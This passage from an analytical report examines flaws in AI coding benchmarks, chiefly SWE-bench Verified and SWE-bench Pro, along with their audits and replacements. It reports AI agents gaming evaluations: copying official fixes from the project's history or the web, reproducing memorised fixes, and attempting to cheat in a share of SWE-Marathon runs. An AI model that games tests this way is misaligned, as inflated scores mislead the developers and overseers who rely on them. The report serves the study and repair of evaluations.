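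| Flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a detail that the description leaves out | 49 | A fix to a diagram tool must contain a function called get_annotation |
| The tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 26 | The report describes one bug in a mathematics function, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 7 | |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 tasks in doubt are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody re-examined the other 362. Even this minimum is well above the 2025 estimate. The six-point rise that OpenAI was trying to interpret amounts to 30 tasks, far fewer than the 82 in doubt.

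Three reviewers had passed each of these tasks in 2024, but they weren't necessarily careless. If 16.4% of the 539 survivors were faulty, the reviewers had missed about 88 faulty tasks while removing about 1,160 tasks. If all the removed tasks were faulty, the reviewers caught 93% of the faulty tasks and still left one survivor in six faulty. OpenAI admits that the filter was probably overzealous, so the true catch rate was probably lower. Reviewers can be good at spotting faults and still produce a poor benchmark if most of the candidate tasks are faulty. Ding found hidden names and paths in a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks that used release notes or model-written summaries as instructions, and in almost none where the makers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

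The benchmark had also been in use so long that models had memorized parts of it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a parameter called edit_only. The task description didn't explicitly ask for it, but the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and each could reproduce parts of some fixes or task descriptions from memory.

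The unfair tests thus became a shortcut for agents that remembered the official fix, because only they would know which name to use. OpenAI published striking examples of memorised fixes, but we can't tell from them how many points memory added to anyone's score. The company stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro.

### The recommended replacement

Scale AI had released Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 731 of them public. They tried to prevent both known problems. To keep the tasks out of training data, they took public code only from projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse, and bought private code from startups. To prevent false fails, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where needed, the function names the tests expected. They also removed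 tests that were irrelevant or too broad. This was fair to the agents but may have left some fixes barely tested.

OpenAI recommended Pro because its models seemed to remember less of it. The announcement describes no review of Pro's tests.

The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The tests often checked less than the task asked for. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. In another, the project had first implemented "is not one of" so that it did the same as "is one of", and the benchmark had copied tests that required the mistake. A commenter who later examined the full set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and got no reply after reporting this in the benchmark's repository.

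By then Pro was replacing Verified elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to Pro, explaining in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that developers were already doing the same. The top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that increase came from a change in test conditions. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists GPT-5 at 23.3% in the original results and 41.8% in the current ranking, apparently because later runs allowed more steps and had no cost limit.

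The software that Scale AI supplied for running SWE-bench Pro tasks included each project's later history, so models could copy the official fix. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported on 25 June 2026 that 63% of the passes by Claude Opus 4.8 had come from looking up the fix in that history or on the web, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). With both routes closed, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The copied passes had accounted for about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without copying.

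OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July. An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The other 445 tasks got no detailed review, so these figures exclude any faults the filter missed.

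OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce a detail that the instructions don't mention. These were the most common, according to Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably guess.
- **Low-coverage tests** let an incomplete fix pass. The agents' review made this the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%, or about 30 and 69 tasks.
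- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behaviour. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, the instructions showed one space where the tests required two.

The first two types cause false fails, and the third causes false passes. A misleading prompt will usually cause a false fail too, because an agent that follows the instructions fails the tests. Copying from the project's history, probably the shortcut that raises scores most in Pro, isn't among the four types.

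### What an auditor sees in a list of failures

The LessWrong audit and OpenAI's audit differ on which flaw is most common, and much of the difference probably comes from how the auditors chose tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 10 with tests that are too strict and 10 with tests that are too lenient. A good agent fails 9 of the tasks with strict tests, 1 of those with lenient tests and 20 of the 80 sound tasks. An auditor who reads only these 30 failures will find 9 strict tests and 1 lenient test, and may conclude that lenient tests are rare. An auditor who reads 30 tasks at random should find about 3 of each.

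OpenAI's audit of Verified started from failures and found no large group of lenient tests. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, also started from failures. It reviewed 152 code changes that failed Pro's tests but that its own grading model rated highly, and judged 23% to be valid solutions of a different design. That method can't find false passes because it only examines failures. UTBoost started from passes and found wrong fixes among them. OpenAI's filter for Pro examined whole attempts as well as the tests. It found lenient tests, though fewer than the engineers found when they read the same tasks.

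Companies that sell models, like other users, benefit when a benchmark stops marking correct solutions as failures. OpenAI's safety team had a better reason to start with failures, because underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it. Neither reason leads anyone to look closely at solutions that passed.

### Who looked, and how long it took

The dates below are those of the main public audits. In several cases individual users had complained earlier.

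| Fault | Benchmark released | Audit published | Delay | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair tests in SWE-bench | October 2023 | August 2024 | 10 months | OpenAI |
| Unfair tests and memorised fixes in Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | OpenAI |
| Lenient tests in Pro | September 2025 | February 2026 | 5 months | A LessWrong author |
| Copied fixes in Pro | September 2025 | June 2026 | 9 months | Cursor |
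| Unfair tests in Pro | September 2025 | July 2026 | 10 months | OpenAI |

This gives some support to the release-and-repair argument. Users found the faults, and they found Pro's sooner than Verified's. OpenAI partly credits better models, which can now inspect tests and failed attempts on a scale that used to be impractical. Attention also helped, as the first outside audit of Pro came a day after OpenAI's recommendation.

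Evidence that Pro's tests were poor was public in February, but OpenAI didn't withdraw its recommendation for another four and a half months. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in the meantime with a Pro score and an asterisk about memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote to its scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

The argument also assumed that somebody would pay for the work. OpenAI's three audits took at least 7,355 individual reviews. At an illustrative 20 minutes each, that is about 2,450 hours, sixteen times as long as the thorough search in the earlier worked example. A university group could hardly have afforded it, and most benchmarks will never have a user with OpenAI's money and reasons to spend it.

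Another drawback of relying on one large user is that people may doubt its motives. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accuses OpenAI in its headline of a double standard for rejecting the benchmark just after a rival model, Grok 4.5, overtook OpenAI. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit came out in the same week as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro in one company's tests, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks.

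The finding doesn't depend on OpenAI's word, though the timing may have been convenient. The LessWrong audit came first, and Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, had reported in May that Pro's grader had a 32% error rate. That figure came from a random sample of 30 tasks, described in CodingFleet's *SWE-bench Pro Explained*. Outsiders could settle the matter more easily if they had OpenAI's verdict on each task. OpenAI published all of its reviewers' ratings in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it released no such labels with either 2026 audit.

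### Repairs that don't reach the benchmark

Scale AI also made small repairs to *SWE-Bench Pro*. According to the repository's news list, the company removed outdated tests on 9 February 2026, including some that worked only in 2025. The repository had no numbered releases, so a score from January and one from March could come from different tests under the same name.

Scale AI doesn't seem to have responded publicly to OpenAI's audit. In late October 2026, its SWE-bench Pro page still ranked models and didn't mention the audit.

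Meanwhile, users who want a sound test have made their own repairs. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model, still reported a Pro score in August, but only after its developers changed the official software so that agents couldn't read the fix in the project's history. Private repairs like this make a team's results more trustworthy but harder to compare with other teams' results. Scores on Verified were also hard to compare, because OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of its 500 tasks, while Anthropic ran one model on 489 and later ones on all 500.

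Epoch AI handles this better. It runs 484 of SWE-bench Verified's tasks and numbers the versions of its own setup, with a dated note on each change. When a major upgrade in February 2026 raised scores, Epoch named the new setup version 2.0.0, reran the key models and by default showed only scores from that version. It now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

Terminal-Bench's own maintainers also work this way, making repairs prompted by users and releasing new numbered versions. Terminal-Bench has far fewer tasks than SWE-bench Pro, which makes repair easier, and its maintainers have sponsors and stayed involved after release.

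### After Pro

OpenAI did not name a successor in July, and none has clearly taken Pro's place. The ranking company Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in mid-June because models were copying fixes. Codex and GPT-5.5 immediately moved ahead of Claude Code and Opus 4.8 in its rankings. But DeepSWE's graders also pass some incomplete fixes.

Some newer benchmarks do more checking before release. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, each very long, and its developers had reviewers attack the tests and the environment. Agents still tried to cheat in 13.8% of runs. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Every test must fail on a dummy program, a check similar to running an agent that does nothing. By August, Vetto had released *ProgramBench Vetted*, with 50 new tasks and extra checks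 for fairness and cheating. This was a quick response to a new benchmark's weaknesses, but it came from a different company and left the original 200 tasks unchanged.

Others keep their tasks secret. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from private company code, which no model should have memorised. OpenAI now also reports results from Expert-SWE, an internal test on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. Secrecy protects a benchmark from memorisation, but it also prevents outside users from finding faults, as they did with Pro. Ganhotra wants companies to publish an audit trail of what reviewers checked and removed with every score, including scores from internal benchmarks.
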